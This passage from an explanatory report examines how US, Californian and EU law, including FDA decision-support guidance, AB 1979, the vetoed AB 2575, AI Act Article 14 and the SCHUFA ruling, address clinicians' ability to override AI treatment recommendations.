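| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Developers, with related duties for hospitals | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| SCHUFA judgment (EU) | Organisations that produce scores or act on them | Court ruling of December 2023 |

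An "override" button is the simplest way to try to comply with a rule about human judgement, but whether it is enough depends on the rule.

### When is decision support a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. If it does, the developer may need the agency's authorisation before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the software has to meet four conditions:

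1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

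The software that recommends an anticoagulant for the woman with atrial fibrillation easily meets the first two, because it reads facts already in her record. The third is harder to meet and has changed the most in practice.

The fourth condition helps a doctor who might disagree more than the others do. If the screen shows only "start an anticoagulant", the doctor has to trust the advice or ignore it. If it also shows which facts the formula used and where the 2% threshold came from, the doctor can notice, for example, that the kidney test is a month old. Software that hides its reasoning would fail this condition even with an override button, which the condition doesn't require.

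In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets the four conditions with a new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Developers had struggled with the fourth condition, and Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet". Under the new guidance, developers can summarize the general approach and should put the information that matters most to the decision first. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short summary, but it could describe the formula accurately and still leave out the assumption behind the hospital's threshold, that a major bleed is 1.2 times as bad as a stroke.

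The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because clinicians can't use even a good explanation if they have no time to read it. Sepsis alerts like those that Beebe and Hart received call for quick action, so they would probably still count as devices. The FDA would then supervise the alerts, but nurses would gain no right to refuse them, because the agency regulates the product and not the hospital's instructions to staff.

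The exemption also applies only to software for health professionals. The slider that lets the woman's doctor enter how bad a bleed would be for her could be exempt, but the same slider on her phone might count as a medical device.

### From a list of options to a single recommendation

The 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". Software that "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" also failed the third condition, because the guidance counted this as a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. On that reading, software that showed only "stroke risk 3% a year" was a device, even though it named no treatment.

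| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | Device | Still fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce the rules "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | The statement that excluded scores is gone, and the FDA won't enforce the rules against some of them |
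| Advice for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion. The agency has said only that it won't enforce its requirements for some single recommendations and risk scores, not that they meet the third condition. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the result for developers is the same for now, but the agency can withdraw the policy if it sees a need.

They also quote the FDA's examples, which show how narrow the exceptions are. The agency would leave alone a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It would require review before sale if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, and it would also regulate the program if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. The woman's score estimates her risk over a year from ordinary facts in her record,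 so it looks much more like the first version, though the FDA doesn't state how far ahead the predicted event must be.

Supporters of the change argue that the old rule made software worse. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports the complaint that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" where guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. For example, a patient with an underactive thyroid usually needs replacement hormone, and listing two inferior treatments as well wouldn't help anyone. Critics of the old rule, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also argued that Congress had never required a list of options. According to Covington, the FDA seemed to have relied heavily on the statute's use of the plural "recommendations".

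The main argument against the change is that a wrong score can harm patients even when the doctor makes the decision. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about scores that nobody has properly validated, and they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety. The FDA also issued the guidance without first asking for public comment.

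Requiring a list of options was a poor way to protect choice. The experiments described earlier don't show that several options are safer than one, and a developer could have satisfied the old rule by listing three anticoagulants. It also makes sense to stop excluding scores, since a probability alone doesn't specify a treatment. But someone other than the developer should still check the scores.

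According to Covington, the FDA doesn't define when a single option is "clinically appropriate" under the new exception. The anticoagulant, the heart device and no treatment can each be reasonable for the woman, depending on how she feels about bleeding, so software that shows her doctor only the anticoagulant shouldn't qualify. A developer could reply that guidelines recommend the drug for patients at her level of risk, and that the FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific approved drug for a doctor to consider. The FDA could settle this by stating that an option is the only appropriate one if it would still be best for patients with quite different priorities.

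The guidance doesn't address AI directly either. Covington notes that it leaves open how the conditions apply to clinician-facing chatbots, whose reasoning is often the hardest to review.

### Federal rules on transparency and discrimination

A 2024 federal transparency rule covers some of the information that the FDA's guidance lets developers summarise. To get federal certification, an electronic record system has to let users look up details of its predictive tools, such as what data they were built on, how well they performed in tests and whether anyone checked them for fairness. The rule applies to the developer of the record system, and because it concerns information, having an override button doesn't affect compliance. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that relies on the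 information would be wise to require it in its contracts.

A separate anti-discrimination rule under the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI. A hospital that uses CHA2DS2-VASc, for example, should have considered whether the point for being female is justified. Letting doctors override the score doesn't meet this duty, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that a formula disadvantages a whole group.

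California's own law on bias, SB 503, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it applies to both developers and the organisations that use their software. Developers must document how they evaluated a system for bias and how well its training data represented different groups. Those organisations, including healthcare providers, must monitor the system's effects and address the problems they find. Unlike the federal rule, SB 503 covers only AI systems.

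### What California's AB 1979 preserves

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. When AI decision support informs a patient's care, they must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". They also can't let AI perform by itself a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

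The first drafts were much stricter. Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes the March version, which banned AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional. Taken literally, that could have outlawed the woman's stroke score, since choosing a treatment takes judgement. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), from May, shows that by late April the bill allowed decision support on two conditions. No clinical decision could be "based solely on" the software's output, and a professional had to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving any decision based on it. Legislators had dropped both conditions by July, when they introduced the "reasonable steps" wording.

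If a doctor signed 200 pre-filled prescriptions without reading any of them, the hospital would have broken the law under the April wording, which required the doctor to exercise judgement. The hospital may well have complied with the final wording, which requires only that the doctor retain the ability to exercise judgement, because the doctor could have stopped to think at any point. Holland & Knight's summary of the law, "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", describes the April version better than the one that Newsom signed.

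Under the stricter wording, hospitals would probably have made doctors document that they had exercised judgement, which would have been a burden because clinicians can get hundreds of recommendations a week. On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans in psychotherapy. He objected partly because professionals would have had to approve even routine screening results, according to Azra Bihorac's article *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). He might well have vetoed a stricter AB 1979 for a similar reason.

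The softer text also reduced opposition to the bill, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Medical Association as an opponent of the earlier version and reported that the California Hospital Association opposed it unless amended. The hospital association is neutral on the amended bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*. In August, the Medical Board of California still listed the record-system company Epic and the health system Kaiser Permanente as opponents, though it cautioned that the latest amendments might have changed some positions.

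Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model advised them. She took this as evidence that having a human involved doesn't solve every problem with AI. The finding is a good reason to regulate the software, but it also shows a limitation of her law, because the misled clinicians could presumably still judge for themselves and that didn't protect their patients.

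The statute doesn't define "reasonable steps", so regulators and courts will have to decide whether an override button counts as one in a given case. It might be enough for the woman's doctor, who has the authority to choose another treatment and can do it in one click, but it probably shouldn't be for a nurse whose hospital forbids her to use the button without a physician's approval. However, the law protects judgement only within a provider's "scope of practice", meaning what the licence allows, and the hospital could argue that skipping a blood test after a sepsis alert lies outside a nurse's scope.

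Enforcement is also uneven. The Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart deals with physicians who break the law, and licensing boards can seek court orders against unlicensed practice. Boards keep their other existing powers. The section on clinical judgement doesn't mention retaliation or create a complaints procedure for a nurse who feels pressured to follow an alert.

The law may not apply to simple scores, because it covers only AI systems. California defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A machine-learning model that predicts strokes fits that definition, but CHADS2, which uses fixed points, probably doesn't. A hospital could therefore pressure doctors just as hard to follow a points score without breaking this law.

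### The vetoed protection for overrides

AB 2575 would have filled some of these gaps. An earlier version, recorded in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required hospitals and clinics to tell anyone who used decision support, in writing, that workers providing direct patient care were authorised to override it. That notice would have cleared up the confusion at UC Davis, where staff felt that a "recommended" protocol was compulsory. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote, though the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) still describes it. The enrolled text on the same page, which went to Newsom, contains only a rule against retaliation and a clause on liability.

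The first would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on the software while using professional judgement. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the software's output.

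That last exception could have caused arguments over policies such as a hospital's rule to draw blood whenever the sepsis alert goes off. A manager would call the rule a standard procedure, which a nurse has to follow, while the nurse would call it a requirement to defer to the software, which the hospital can't enforce. Both descriptions seem fair, and the text doesn't clearly favour either.

Critics thought the rule protected workers too much. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reports that members of one of its committees worried in April that the bill might free employees from accountability and put all of it on the employer. Legislators then added the word "solely" and the list of duties. The California Hospital Association still described the bill as forbidding hospitals to act against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the bill's protection, because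 if a nurse ignored obvious signs of sepsis and the patient died, the hospital could have disciplined her for falling below the standard of care.

In its letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the association also argued that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make decisions. If that is true, hospitals had little to lose from a ban on punishing overrides except the cost of defending against weak complaints. But in a press release from the union National Nurses United, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, accused healthcare corporations of wanting machines to overrule nurses and said "they want us to stay quiet about it".

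The liability clause concerned superseding causes, which are later events that end an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility for harm. Suppose the woman takes the anticoagulant because faulty software misread her kidney test, and she has a serious bleed. The developer might argue that her doctor's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have removed that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software. The developer could still have argued that the doctor was, say, 70% to blame, and presented evidence of clear warnings. Individual clinicians would have kept all their usual defences in malpractice cases.

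Under this clause of AB 2575, the button could have reduced the developer's share of the blame but could not have eliminated it by itself. If an unused button removed all responsibility, a developer would have a reason to include one but little reason to make it easy to use.

Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise. Holland & Knight adds that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical. The message doesn't discuss the liability clause, so his opinion of it is unknown.

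The first objection has some force, although the bill's drafters tried to address it. Under the bill, the Commissioner would not have had to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed that it dismissed a nurse for a dangerous decision and not for the override, it would be hard to judge whether the claim was honest without knowing whether the decision was dangerous. The word "solely" creates a problem for workers as well, because a hospital that wanted to punish an override could add that the nurse had been late twice that month. A later bill could let a panel of clinicians advise the Commissioner, and could replace "solely" with a test of whether the override was a substantial reason for the punishment. Holland & Knight reports that Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to try again.

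For now, Californian clinicians have a legal promise that they can use their own judgement, but no specific protection if they use it to go against the software. Nonalgorithmic makes this point about clinicians who resist a system their institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Unions were still fairly pleased with the governor's decisions overall. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that seven of the nine AI bills unions had backed became law, but that the governor vetoed the two meant to protect healthcare workers.

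SB 947, which he did sign, may help a little. From July 2027, employers in California can't discipline or dismiss an employee based on software output alone, and a person has to support the decision with other evidence. If a hospital's dashboard shows that a nurse overrides more alerts than her colleagues, a manager can't discipline her on that basis alone. But the manager can still discipline her after reading her notes and disagreeing with her decisions.

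The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), a bill in Congress, would give clinicians a national right to override AI and protect those who exercise that right. Providing an override button would not satisfy a law of this kind if staff could lose their jobs for using it. The bill currently imposes no duties, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends.

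### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what people need to disagree with a system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

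Most AI that recommends treatments will count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. EU device rules generally require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028. For emergency patient triage AI, which the Act lists separately, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

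An override button covers only the last item on Article 14's list. A system that presented its advice as certain and didn't explain its limits would fall short even if doctors could dismiss the advice with one click. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who needs a physician's permission to act on her doubts arguably lacks that authority. The hospital could name the physician as the overseer instead, but the physician would have to be reachable in time for the oversight to be effective.

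Regulators enforce these duties on companies and hospitals. The duties don't require the woman's doctor to disagree with anything, or the software to include a question about what she wants. A system could satisfy Article 14 by helping doctors spot its errors, even if its threshold were set as if all patients cared equally about avoiding bleeding.

### Can a risk score be a decision in itself?

European data protection law can apply before a person acts on a risk score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations used to answer that a decision wasn't solely automated if software produced a score and a person then made the decision.

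A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could claim that it had decided nothing.

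A hospital resembles the bank in the SCHUFA case if it buys a score from a developer and its doctors follow it nearly every time. But the woman with atrial fibrillation is in a stronger position than the loan applicant, because her doctor can examine her, find out that she dreads a bleed and prescribe something else, and she can refuse the tablets. If doctors mostly follow a score because they have considered each patient and agree with it, their decisions aren't solely automated in any ordinary sense. The SCHUFA ruling also concerned a contract with a bank, so a court would have to decide whether to extend its reasoning to treatment.

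The judgment is more likely to apply to scores that control access to care. Suppose an outside company scores referrals to a heart clinic, and the clinic turns away everyone below a cut-off unless a doctor presses a button to override the score, which happens twice in 5,000 referrals. The patients who are turned away never meet the doctor and can't explain their circumstances. Their situation is similar to the loan applicant's, and the rarely used button would be poor evidence that a human had made the decisions.

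If a score counts as an automated decision, the organisation can use it only on limited grounds, such as the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows it with suitable safeguards. The grounds are narrower if the decision relies on health data. In many cases the patient must also be able to give their view, contest the result and have a person intervene. The hospital may be responsible as well as the developer, especially if the hospital calculates the score itself. The hospital's safest course is to make sure that each case is reviewed by someone who has the authority to change the outcome and enough time and information to disagree with the score.
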